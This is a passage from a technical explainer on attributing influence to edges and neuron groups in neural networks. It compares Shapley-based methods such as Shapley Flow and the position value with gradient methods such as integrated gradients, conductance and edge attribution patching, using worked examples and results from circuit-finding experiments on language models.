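The scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and 1 for $t_1$, and 3 and −3 for $t_2$. If the payoff is $t_1 + t_2$, it equals 6 with $x_1$ alone, 0 with $x_2$ alone and 2 with both, so the scores are 4 and −2, the sums of the scores for each target. The total for $x_2$ doesn't show that it excites $t_1$ and suppresses $t_2$. Adding absolute values would avoid this cancellation, but the scores would no longer add up to the group's activation.

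No similar proof exists for source groups. Additivity applies when payoffs are added and the players stay the same, but merging sources changes the players. In the previous section's example, the separate scores of $b$ and $c$ added up to 1.33, but together they scored 1.5 as a single player.

One run of the network with a given coalition produces the activations of all the targets, so a researcher can save them and regroup the targets later without running the network again. Regrouping the sources generally requires new runs, because it creates coalitions that the earlier runs did not cover.

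### Why local scores do not multiply into a score for the output

It is tempting to score the edges between each pair of neighbouring layers, then combine the scores to find each source's effect on the output. *Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks* proposes a rule of this kind. If a neuron $y$ has an influence $r(y)$ on the output, the rule divides it among the neuron's sources in proportion to their Shapley values:

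$$r(x_k \leftarrow y) = \frac{\phi_k}{\sum_i \phi_i}\, r(y)$$

Repeating this step backwards from the output gives every neuron a score in a single pass. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) explain in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* that the result is exact in a completely linear network. In such a network, each route from a source to the output contributes the product of its weights and the source's difference from its baseline, and the source's Shapley value is the sum of these contributions.

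A nonlinearity breaks the rule even in a tiny network. Take two sources, $a = b = 1$, with baselines of zero, and one neuron in each of the next two layers:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(2a + b), \qquad y = \text{ReLU}(h - 1)$$

With both sources present, $h = 3$ and $y = 2$. The Shapley values for $h$ are 2 and 1, and all of $y$ comes from $h$, so the rule splits the output into 1.33 for $a$ and 0.67 for $b$. The true Shapley values depend on the output for each coalition, which is 1 for $a$ alone, 0 for $b$ alone and 2 for both. These outputs give 1.5 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$. The results differ because the local game between $h$ and $y$ uses only the outputs at $h = 0$ and $h = 3$, and not those at $h = 2$ and $h = 1$, the values $h$ takes when one source is missing.

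The paper that proposed the rule calls it a crude approximation in deep networks for a related reason. The rule assumes that neurons' activations are independent, which is generally untrue across layers. For instance, if two successive neurons can never be active together, no influence should pass through the pair, but the rule still counts some.

DeepLIFT has the same weakness. It explains predictions by passing differences from a baseline back through the layers. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) adapted it into Deep SHAP, which combines Shapley values for small parts of the network into approximate values for the whole. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), DeepLIFT gives biased estimates of Shapley values because it relies on chaining and local approximations. More computation will not remove this bias, though it reduces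 the random error from sampling too few orders.

Chen and colleagues also describe a variant, the RevealCancel rule, that reduces the error. It puts the sources that raise a neuron's total into one group and those that lower it into another, computes exact Shapley values for the two groups, and divides each group's value among its members in proportion to their signals. For the silent neuron with three sources, this gives −0.38, 1.5 and −1.13, fairly close to the exact values of −0.17, 1.33 and −1.17. The rule would not help in the two-layer example, because both sources raise $h$ and so belong to the same group.

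Local scores are still valid for influence on the immediate target, but influence on the output needs the output as the payoff.

### Edges as players: Shapley Flow

In *Shapley Flow*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2021) assign credit for a model's output to the edges of a graph. They designed the method for causal graphs of a model's input features, in which an edge from age to blood pressure, for example, means that age affects blood pressure. They did not test it on neurons or groups of neurons, but the extension is natural because a neural network is also a graph in which each node computes its value from earlier ones. It is also easier in one respect, because researchers know a network's connections exactly, whereas they have to guess or estimate a causal graph.

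The method compares an actual input with a baseline called the background input. Each edge carries its source's current value to its target. Removing an edge makes the target keep using the source's value from the background input, while the source's other targets can still receive its current value.

Wang and colleagues use a logical OR to show why removing edges one at a time is not enough. The output is 1 if either of two sources is 1. Both sources are 1 in the actual input and 0 in the background. Removing either edge alone leaves the output at 1, so both edges would score zero, although together they account for the whole output. If the edges are instead added one after the other, the first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each edge's average contribution over the two orders is one half.

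If the graph has only one layer of edges, the Shapley value for edges is the ordinary Shapley value with the sources as players. Graphs with more layers need additional rules, because the same signal crosses several edges on its way to the output.

A cut divides the nodes into an upstream side, which contains all the starting nodes, and a downstream side, which contains the output. No edge may run from the downstream side back to the upstream side. The edges that cross the cut are the inputs to everything downstream. Shapley Flow requires completeness at every cut, whatever its depth in the graph, which means that the scores of the edges crossing it must add up to the output for the actual input minus the output for the background.

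The three-source example from the previous section can illustrate this with one addition. Suppose that $b$ and $c$ both copy an earlier neuron $g$, and that the output is:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(3a + b + c - 1)$$

With ordinary Shapley values, the edge from $a$ to $y$ would get different scores depending on where the network is cut. Both $a$ and $g$ are 1 in the actual input and 0 in the background. One cut separates $y$ from everything else, and the edges from $a$, $b$ and $c$ to $y$ cross it. If these three edges were ordinary players, the edge from $a$ would get a score of 2.67. Another cut also places $g$, $b$ and $c$ downstream. The remaining network then has two inputs, $a$ and $g$, and the ordinary Shapley value gives the edge from $a$ a score of 2.5.

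Wang and colleagues' boundary consistency axiom requires an edge that crosses two cuts to have the same score in both. They argue that otherwise, describing the inside of a model in more detail would change the credit given to upstream edges, even though the model had not changed.

A **history** is a list of edge updates that leads from the background to the actual input. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021) describe the process in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*. Each node has a memory slot for each of its sources, and every slot initially holds a background value. Updating an edge copies the source's current value into the target's slot, and the target then recalculates its own value. Two targets of the same source can therefore hold different values for it partway through a history.

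A history can also update the same edge more than once. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$, both at 6, feed $t = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 10)$, and that $y = 2t$. A history can update the edge from $x_1$ to $t$, then the edge from $t$ to $y$, then the edge from $x_2$ to $t$, and then the edge from $t$ to $y$ again. The first update of the edge from $t$ to $y$ leaves $y$ at 0, and the second raises it to 4.

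**Depth-first orderings.** Only some histories give boundary-consistent scores, and depth-first search generates them. The search starts at a source, follows one edge to its target, and continues along one of the target's outgoing edges until it reaches the output. It credits the change in the output to every edge on that path. It then returns to the most recent node with an unused outgoing edge and continues from there. The Shapley Flow score of an edge is its average credit over all the orders in which the search could have taken the outgoing edges. In symbols, if $\pi$ is one ordering of the paths, $D$ is the number of possible orderings, and $P_q^{\pi}$ is the list of paths that come before path $q$:

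$$\tilde{\phi}(q) = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{\pi}\left[\tilde{\nu}(P_q^{\pi} + q) - \tilde{\nu}(P_q^{\pi})\right], \qquad \phi(e) = \sum_{q \,\ni\, e} \tilde{\phi}(q)$$

Here $\tilde{\nu}$ is the output after the updates on the listed paths, and the second sum covers all paths that contain the edge $e$.

Once the search enters $g$, it must finish both $b$ and $c$ before turning to $a$. This leaves four orders, the same four that the Owen value uses when $b$ and $c$ form a group. The edge from $a$ to $y$ gets 2.5 in every cut, the edge into $g$ gets 1.5, and the edges through $b$ and $c$ get 0.75 each. Wang and colleagues note this connection with the Owen value for any tree.

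Under boundary consistency, adding detail downstream does not change the scores of upstream edges. The scores still depend on the graph, however, and an edge's score can change when someone adds a common source behind two other nodes. For example, the edge from $a$ would score 2.67 if $b$ and $c$ were separate starting nodes.

A node's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges. For a node in the middle of the graph, this equals the sum of the scores of its incoming edges. In the example with $y = 2t$, the edges from $x_1$ and $x_2$ get 2 each, which add up to the 4 on the edge from $t$ to $y$.

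Edges that follow one another do not have to share credit. If a signal of 10 passes through a chain of neurons that copy it, every edge gets 10, however long the chain is. If all of a network's neurons were put into one game instead, each extra copy would reduce the others' scores. Because each edge gets full credit, scores from different depths should never be added together, as the sum would count the same signal repeatedly.

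The method can be applied to neuron groups by letting each edge carry all the activations of its source group at once. The payoff is always the output, so the scores measure an edge's influence on the output rather than on its target group. The main obstacle is the number of paths, because a network with four fully connected layers of 20 groups each has 160,000 paths to a single output, and every ordering includes them all.

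### What the experiments with Shapley Flow found

Wang and colleagues began with linear models because they could calculate the right answers for them. A feature's direct effect is its weight times its difference from its background value. Its indirect effect is how much the output changes when the feature changes and the features it influences respond. They used random ten-node graphs, a health survey of 9,932 people where the model predicts survival, and census records of 32,561 people where it predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

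The Shapley Flow paper compares its method with three other ways of giving Shapley scores to features. Independent SHAP changes each feature without changing the others. On-manifold SHAP fills in missing features with values that are typical given the rest. Asymmetric Shapley values (ASV) add causes before their effects. Shapley Flow had an average error of 0.0 for both direct and indirect effects on all three datasets. Independent SHAP also had an average error of 0.0 for direct effects, but its average error for indirect effects was 0.8 on the health data and 1.1 on the random graphs. On the same two datasets, ASV had average errors of 1.5 and 1.2 for direct effects and 0.6 and 1.1 for indirect effects.

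Wang and colleagues present this easy test as a sanity check. In a linear model every order gives the same contributions, so averaging over orders changes nothing. The test confirms that edge scores can show both kinds of effect at once, but it barely tests how well the method handles interactions.

For nonlinear models there were no right answers to compare with, so the evidence is individual cases. For one person in the health survey, age scores 0.10 with independent SHAP and 0.16 with ASV, and Shapley Flow traces part of its effect through blood pressure. On-manifold SHAP gives age −0.26, as if being older protected the person. For someone in the census data, age looks unimportant in all three feature scores, but the edge scores show that it raises the prediction along some paths and lowers it along others. A single score for a neuron group could hide the same kind of cancellation. Wang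 and colleagues warn that their causal graphs are oversimplified, so these cases illustrate the method and are not findings about health or income.

### Inherited and added influence

Janzing and colleagues criticize Shapley Flow for its complexity and distinguish the strength of an edge from a node's "intrinsic contribution". In their example, a delay to train A delays train B, which in turn delays train C. The edge from B to C is strong because C waits for B, but B's intrinsic contribution is only the delay it added to the one inherited from A, which may be zero. A strong edge is therefore not evidence that the influence began at the node where the edge starts.

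Shapley Flow can separate the two if every node has an extra source that represents what it adds by itself. Without such sources, it treats every node except the starting ones as fully determined by earlier nodes. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection and proposes DAG-SHAP, which also treats edges as players, partly to give intermediate features their own credit. Wang and colleagues did add such sources in their experiments with real data, which weakens the objection.

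The problem mostly disappears for a trained network that runs without randomness, because the input fully determines each hidden neuron's activation. Every hidden neuron therefore has an intrinsic contribution of zero, so intrinsic contribution can't be used to compare hidden neurons. The distinction still matters for interpreting an edge, since a source group with a strong edge may only be passing on a signal that an earlier group produced.

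### The position value

Game theorists had treated links as players long before. In *On the position value for communication situations*, Borm, Owen and Tijs (1992) studied a rule that R. Meessen had proposed in a 1988 master's thesis. The rule applies to people who can cooperate only if a chain of communication links connects them. Gavilán, Manuel and Van Den Brink (2022) explain in *A Family of Position Values for Directed Communication Situations* that the worth of a set of links is what all the people together could earn if only those links existed. Each link gets its Shapley value in this game, and the two people it joins split that value equally.

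*Applied Cooperative Game Theory*, a set of teaching materials, gives an example with three people in a line, where one link joins the first and second and another joins the second and third. They earn 1 only if all three cooperate. Both links are necessary, so each is worth 1/2. Splitting each link's value equally between the two people it joins gives the three people 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The Myerson value, an older rule with people as the players, gives each person 1/3, even though the middle person connects the other two.

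In a neural network, the position value would score edges in a chain differently from Shapley Flow. If a neuron copies a signal of 10 from a source to the output, the position value would give each of the two edges 5, because both are necessary. Shapley Flow gives each edge 10. The position value is suited to dividing a fixed total across the whole network, while Shapley Flow is suited to showing how much passes through each edge.

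The two methods also calculate node scores differently. The position value gives half of a link's score to each end, while Shapley Flow counts only a node's outgoing edges. Gavilán and colleagues extend the position value to directed links and let the two ends receive unequal shares, in the same proportion for every link. Counting only outgoing edges is like giving each link's whole score to the node where it starts.

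### Query, key and value inputs as players

A game with few players avoids most of these complications. *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) uses such a game on transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer processes text in pieces called tokens, and its attention heads move information between token positions. A head compares a query from the current position with a key from each other position to select where to copy information from, and the information it copies is called a value. Queries, keys and values are each vectors of many activations, so treating one of these vectors as a player is much like treating a group of neurons as a player.

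The method needs two prompts with different answers, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". It runs "Paris" and "Rome" through the model separately and subtracts one final representation from the other to find the direction that separates the answers. A head's importance is how much the change in its output between the two prompts points in this direction.

In the game for a single head, a channel (query, key or value) is present if it comes from the first prompt and absent if it comes from the second. This is patching, with the second prompt as the baseline. If $S_C$ is the head's importance when only the channels in $C$ are present, the query's Shapley value is:

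$$\phi_Q = \tfrac{1}{3}(S_Q - S_\emptyset) + \tfrac{1}{6}(S_{QK} - S_K) + \tfrac{1}{6}(S_{QV} - S_V) + \tfrac{1}{3}(S_{QKV} - S_{KV})$$

The formulas for the key and the value have the same form. There are only eight coalitions, so the Shapley values can be calculated exactly. Suppose $S_C$ is 0 without the value, 2 with the value but not all three channels, and 8 with all three. The query and key then get 2 each, and the value gets 4.

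An edge score also has to show how much of each channel comes from a particular earlier component $i$. The components of a transformer add their outputs to a running total that later components read, so the method can split each channel's signal among them by simple proportion. If $R_{i \to j}$ is the share of component $i$ in a channel of head $j$, the edge score is:

$$E_{i \to j} = S_j\left(\phi_Q R^{(Q)}_{i \to j} + \phi_K R^{(K)}_{i \to j} + \phi_V R^{(V)}_{i \to j}\right)$$

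Only the division among the three channels uses the Shapley value. The formula also multiplies by the head's importance $S_j$, although $\phi_Q$, $\phi_K$ and $\phi_V$ already add up to that importance. The algorithm's description refers to "Shapley ratios", so the method presumably first rescales the three values to add up to 1.

Saurez and colleagues tested whether the highest-scoring edges form a good circuit on three tasks: identifying who receives an object in a sentence with two names, making a verb agree with its subject, and answering multiple-choice questions. The table gives the circuit-model distance, which measures how much the behaviour of circuits of different sizes differs from the full model's, so lower is better. The comparison methods are edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, and EAP-IG, which averages gradients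 along a path. GPT-2 Small has no result for multiple choice because it has no circuit for the task.

| Task | Model | EAP | EAP-IG | Fingerprint method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | GPT-2 Small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Two names | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Two names | Llama 3.2-1B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Two names | OPT-1.3B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Verb agreement | GPT-2 Small | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
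| Verb agreement | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Verb agreement | Llama 3.2-1B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Verb agreement | OPT-1.3B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Multiple choice | Llama 3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Multiple choice | OPT-1.3B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

EAP-IG does better than the fingerprint method in all eleven comparisons. Plain EAP does better in seven, ties in three and does worse in one. Most of the differences are small. Saurez and colleagues aimed to show that their directions can be used to find circuits without gradients, not to beat the other methods. They attribute part of the gap to simplifications in the fingerprint method, which considers only the last position in the text and ignores the rescaling of activations between layers.

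These results do not show how much the Shapley value helps, because the experiments include no version that weights the three channels equally. More direct evidence comes from the channel scores of GPT-2 Small heads whose roles in the two-names task were known from earlier research. The query dominates in heads that copy the correct name to the output, and the key dominates in heads that steer the copying heads away from the repeated name.

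## How are gradient-based scores related to Shapley values?

The Shapley value becomes integrated gradients, the main gradient-based method, when all the sources are added gradually and together instead of one at a time.

### Gradient times activation

Let $F(x)$ be the payoff when the sources have activations $x_1, x_2, \dots$, and let $x'$ be their baseline. Gradient times activation multiplies each source's distance from its baseline by the payoff's rate of change at the actual activations:

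$$G_i = (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

With every source at 1 and baselines of zero, the earlier target $t = \text{ReLU}(3a + b + c - 1)$ is active, so its rate of change with respect to each source is that source's weight. The scores are therefore 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5, but the target's activation is only 4. The scores are calculated as if the target kept falling at the same rate all the way to the baseline, but it reaches zero when $3a + b + c$ is still 1.

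The error can be much larger than this. If a target computes $\text{ReLU}(y - 1)$ and $y$ is 1.01, the output is 0.01 but the score is 1.01. *How Important Is a Neuron?* uses this target to show how the method overshoots, but it sets $y$ just below 1, where the gradient is zero and the method does not overshoot.

The method can also miss a source completely. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then saturates, meaning that it stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit for an output that it produced alone.

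### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG) fixes both problems by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the actual activations:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The number $\alpha$ is the fraction of the distance covered, and it is the same for every source. In the saturation example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. Its average is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1.

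In the three-source example, the total before the ReLU is $5\alpha - 1$, which is positive once $\alpha$ passes 1/5. Before that point every gradient is zero, and after it the gradients are 3, 1 and 1. The averages are therefore four fifths of the weights:

| Method | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4 |
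| Shapley value | 2.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 4 |

The integrated gradients add up to 4 because the small changes along the line sum to the total change between its ends. Sundararajan and colleagues prove this property, called completeness, for any function that is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere, which includes ReLU networks.

The Shapley value splits the bias of −1 equally among the sources, while integrated gradients splits it in proportion to the signals they send.

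The two methods disagree more seriously on the previous section's silent neuron, which had weighted inputs of −1, 4 and −3 and a bias of −1. The weighted inputs cancel at every point on the line, so the total stays at −1, the neuron never activates, and every integrated gradient is zero. Integrated gradients would therefore draw no edges into this neuron. The Shapley values were nonzero (−0.17, 1.33 and −1.17) because some coalitions leave out the sources that suppress the neuron.

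Sundararajan and colleagues compare the methods on $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and baselines of zero. Integrated gradients increases both sources in proportion from zero, so $x_1$ is always the smaller and limits the output. The method therefore gives $x_1$ the whole output of 1. The Shapley value gives each source 1/2 because both are necessary, as the output is zero if either is at its baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

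### Adding sources gradually or one at a time

Cutting the sources into smaller pieces brings their Shapley values closer to their integrated gradients scores. If each source in the three-source example is split into two halves, and all six halves are separate players, the Shapley values of each source's halves add up to 2.53 for $a$ and 0.73 each for $b$ and $c$. These totals are about halfway between the two complete rows of the table. With ever finer slices, they approach 2.4, 0.8 and 0.8. When very many tiny slices are added in a random order, about the same fraction of every source has been added at any point, so the network moves along the straight line that integrated gradients uses.

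Economists call the result the Aumann-Shapley rule, after a 1974 book by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and use it to divide a project's cost among its users. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019) describes it as an extension of the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players, each with a negligible contribution.

A formula that Owen published in 1972 shows when slicing makes no difference. Rozemberczki and colleagues give it as a way to approximate Shapley values:

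$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 e_i(q)\, dq$$

Here $e_i(q)$ is the average change in the payoff from adding source $i$ when each other source is independently present with probability $q$. In the example, adding $a$ changes the payoff by 2 if $b$ and $c$ are both absent and by 3 otherwise, so $e_a(q) = 3 - (1 - q)^2$, and the integral is 8/3.

At $q = 1/2$, each of the other sources is present half the time and absent the other half. At $\alpha = 1/2$, integrated gradients sets every source halfway between its baseline and its actual activation. The two approaches give the same result if the payoff is multilinear, meaning that it is linear in each source when the others stay fixed. The payoff at a source's midpoint is then the average of the payoffs with the source present and absent.

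With both sources at 1, Shapley values and integrated gradients each assign 1/2 to both sources of the product $ab$, because it is multilinear. For $a^2b$, which is not multilinear, the Shapley values are still 1/2 each, because the output is 1 with both sources and 0 otherwise, but the integrated gradients are 2/3 for $a$ and 1/3 for $b$. A ReLU also breaks multilinearity if the target switches on partway along the integration path. The two methods can still agree by symmetry, as they do for two equal sources that must both be present.

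A weighted sum is also multilinear, so integrated gradients gives exact Shapley values for a linear model. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* proves this for a baseline of zero.

Researchers who use integrated gradients can regroup the sources without changing the scores of the other edges. Adding a group gradually also adds each of its members gradually, so the group's integrated gradient is the sum of theirs. Merging $b$ and $c$ gives the group 1.6 and leaves $a$ at 2.4, whereas merging them lowered the Shapley value of $a$ from 2.67 to 2.5.

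### Competing claims of uniqueness

Shapley values and integrated gradients each have a uniqueness theorem. The theorems are compatible because the two methods define symmetry differently, although both satisfy completeness and additivity and give zero to a source that has no effect. In the example of $\min(1, 3)$, the two sources are interchangeable in the Shapley game because the payoff is 1 with both and 0 with either alone. For integrated gradients, symmetry requires equal scores only if the two sources also have equal activations and equal baselines.

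The theorems for integrated gradients are also less settled. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a few axioms allow only path methods, which add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. They also argue that the straight line is the only single path that treats symmetric inputs equally, but acknowledge that averaging over several paths allows other methods, including the Shapley value, whose paths change one input at a time. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It offers four replacements that use additional axioms, such as affine scale invariance, which requires an input's score to stay the same when its units or zero point change.

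### Gradient SHAP

Integrated gradients requires a single baseline. Gradient SHAP samples baselines $b$ from a collection $\mathcal{B}$, such as a source layer's activations on many other images, and takes the gradient at a random point between the baseline and the actual activations. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) gives its formula under the name expected gradient:

$$\text{GS}_i = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim \mathcal{B},\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

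Suppose that $\mathcal{B}$ contains only $x'$. Then $b$ is always $x'$, the distance is constant, and only $\alpha$ remains random. Averaging over a uniformly random $\alpha$ is the same as integrating from 0 to 1:

$$\text{GS}_i = (x_i - x_i')\,\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\left[\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right] = \text{IG}_i$$

*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) makes the same point about financial forecasts. With one baseline, Gradient SHAP is a randomized estimate of integrated gradients. In the three-source example, each sample's score for $a$ is 3 with probability 4/5 and 0 with probability 1/5. As the number of samples grows, the average converges to 2.4, rather than the Shapley value of 2.67.

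With several baselines, the method averages their integrated gradients, and the scores add up to the payoff minus the average baseline payoff. For example, suppose half the baselines have every source at zero and the other half have $a$ at 1 and the others at zero. The average baseline payoff is 1, and the scores are 1.2 for $a$ and 0.9 each for $b$ and $c$, which add up to 3. The score of $a$ halves because half the baselines already include it. Shapley values can use several baselines in the same way. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) defines a version that averages over random baselines. In this example, it gives 1.33 for $a$ and 0.83 each for $b$ and $c$.

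According to the documentation for SHAP, a library for Shapley-based explanations, integrated gradients differ a bit from its Shapley scores, and expected gradients adapt them to approximate those scores. The documentation for Captum, another attribution library, states that Gradient SHAP assumes independent inputs and a linear explanation. Captum's version also adds random noise to the input, so it matches integrated gradients exactly only when the noise is off.

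Captum has one version that attributes a chosen neuron's activation to the network's inputs, and another that attributes the output to the neurons of a hidden layer. An edge between two hidden layers has hidden neurons at both ends. One can score it by treating the part of the network from the source layer to the target as a separate network whose inputs are the source activations.

### Conductance

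Neuron conductance starts from a baseline for the whole network's input, such as a black image, and measures how much of the change in the output passes through a hidden neuron. For a neuron $y$, network inputs $x_i$ and output $F$, *How Important Is a Neuron?* defines it as:

$$\text{Cond}(y) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

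The second form follows from the chain rule. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, show that conductance is integrated gradients on the hidden layer, along a path that is usually curved. The inputs move in a straight line, and they determine the hidden neurons' activations at each point.

The curve can change the scores. Suppose that an input $x$ rises from 0 to 1 and feeds two hidden neurons:

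$$h_1 = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{1}{2}), \qquad h_2 = x, \qquad F = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$$

Both neurons end at 1 and have the same weight, so the Shapley value and integrated gradients along a straight line in the hidden layer both give each neuron 1/2. Conductance gives 2/3 to $h_1$ and 1/3 to $h_2$, because the output activates only when $x$ passes 2/3, and from then on $h_1$ rises twice as fast as $h_2$.

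Conductance scores within a layer add up to the change in the output, and a group's conductance is the sum of its members'. Conductance is useful for explaining how a change in the input reached the output, but it depends on the layers before the source, so it is less suitable as an edge score meant to describe only what happens between two layers.

### The case for integrated gradients between layers

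Integrated gradients also works between two hidden layers, with the source layer's activations as the inputs and a target's activation as the payoff. The argument for using it over other complete methods is that a hidden layer's axes may be arbitrary. Rotating the layer's activations and adjusting the next layer's weights to match leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so a score for interactions between directions in the layer should not depend on the choice of axes.

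Integrated gradients are computed along the straight line from the baseline to the activations, which is the same in any coordinates. If $\Delta$ is the change in activations and $\bar g$ is the gradient averaged along the line, the integrated gradient of a unit vector $d$ is $(d \cdot \Delta)(d \cdot \bar g)$, whatever the other axes are. Rotating the coordinates within a neuron group also leaves the group's total integrated gradient unchanged. The Shapley value of a direction, however, depends on the other axes, because they determine which partial states the coalitions create.

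The argument is strong for layers without natural axes, such as a transformer's residual stream. It is weaker for neurons after a ReLU, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately and so makes the neurons natural axes. A proof that integrated gradients is the only acceptable method also needs the earlier claim that the basic axioms allow only path methods, so the counterexamples to that claim affect the proof too.

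A more basic objection is that completeness may not be worth having. Integrated gradients achieves it by including gradients near the baseline, where almost the whole source layer is off, and it isn't obvious why the network's sensitivity there should affect an explanation of its normal behaviour. The usual reply is that without completeness the scores have no common scale and are hardly attributions at all. This is convincing when the scores are used to state shares of a target's activation, but not when they are used to predict the effect of removing an edge.

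The baseline is also a problem when a graph has several layers. If each neuron's baseline is its average activation, setting the sources to their baselines usually does not put the target at its own. For example, let a source $s$ be 0 on half the inputs and 2 on the rest, and let the target be $\text{ReLU}(s - 1)$. The target's average is 0.5, but its activation is 0 when the source is at its average of 1. The scores for edges into the target then account for its distance from 0, while the scores for edges out of it account for the effect of its distance from 0.5.

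Averaging scores over many inputs may give zero for a source that excites a target on some inputs and suppresses it on others. Taking the root mean square instead avoids this cancellation, but the resulting scores have no sign and no longer satisfy completeness. They may be acceptable for finding strongly connected parts of a network, but not for stating what share of an activation each source contributes.

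### Edge attribution patching

Edge attribution patching (EAP), a comparison method from the previous section, uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge of a language model. Patching replaces an edge's value with its value on a corrupted prompt, such as one with a different name. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, so patching each one separately takes many runs.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give the formula for the edge from component $u$ to component $v$:

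$$\text{EAP}_{u \to v} = (z_u' - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L(s)$$

Here $z_u$ and $z_u'$ are the outputs of $u$ on the normal and corrupted prompts, $L$ is a loss that increases as the model does worse on the task, and $\nabla_v L(s)$ is its gradient with respect to the input of $v$ on the normal prompt $s$. This score is gradient times activation, with the corrupted prompt as the baseline and the sign reversed. Each $z_u$ is a list of numbers, so EAP treats a component's output much like a neuron group.

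EAP also misses edges when the gradient is zero. EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced, averages the gradient over $m$ blends of the two prompts' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their words:

$$\text{EAP-IG}_{u \to v} = (z_u' - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\Big(z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')\Big)$$

In this formula, $z$ and $z'$ without subscripts are the embeddings of the normal and corrupted prompts. Hanna and colleagues use five steps.

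EAP-IG lacks the completeness of integrated gradients because it multiplies the average gradient by the component's whole change. Conductance instead multiplies each gradient by the change at the same point on the path. In the example with $h_1$ and $h_2$, the output is active for the last third of the path, so EAP-IG with many steps gives each edge a score of magnitude 1/3. These add up to 2/3, but the output changes by 1. Patching either edge removes the whole output, an effect of 1, which plain EAP predicts correctly.

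Hanna and colleagues also found mixed results in GPT-2 Small on six language tasks. EAP-IG scores correlated with real patching effects at above 0.8 on every task, and EAP scores always had a lower correlation. But EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's, and any difference was tiny compared with the errors. EAP ranked the full set of edges more accurately. EAP-IG was generally better only at finding the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for building a circuit.

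They also built circuits from the scores and tested how well each circuit did the task when every other edge carried activations from the corrupted prompt. They scaled the results so that 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance on the corrupted prompt. EAP-IG circuits matched or beat EAP circuits, with a gap of about 0.1 for recognizing later years and at least 0.2 for matching capitals to countries. On verb agreement, EAP circuits failed completely below 1,000 edges because they missed a crucial connection from the input. On the two-names task, however, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits from real patching scores quickly exceeded 0.8.

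Averaging the gradients on just the normal and corrupted prompts, without any blends of the two, worked about as well as EAP-IG on five of the six tasks. Much of EAP-IG's improvement over EAP therefore seems to come from using gradients from both prompts, rather than from tracing the path between them accurately.

### Complete Path Contribution

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, start with complete routes through the network instead of edges. A path selects one neuron in each layer, from the input to the output. If $A^l_{i_l}$ is the activation of the selected neuron in layer $l$, and $L$ is the output layer, the path's contribution is:

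$$C_{i_0, i_1, \dots, i_L} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial A^L_{i_L}}{\partial A^{L-1}_{i_{L-1}}} \cdots \frac{\partial A^1_{i_1}}{\partial A^0_{i_0}}\,\frac{\partial A^0_{i_0}}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ rises, the input moves from its baseline to its actual value. The last factor is the input neuron's rate of change, and each factor before it is how strongly one neuron on the path affects the next. Their product is the output's rate of change through this path, and integrating it over $\alpha$ gives the path's contribution. By the chain rule, the contributions of all paths add up to the total change in the output.

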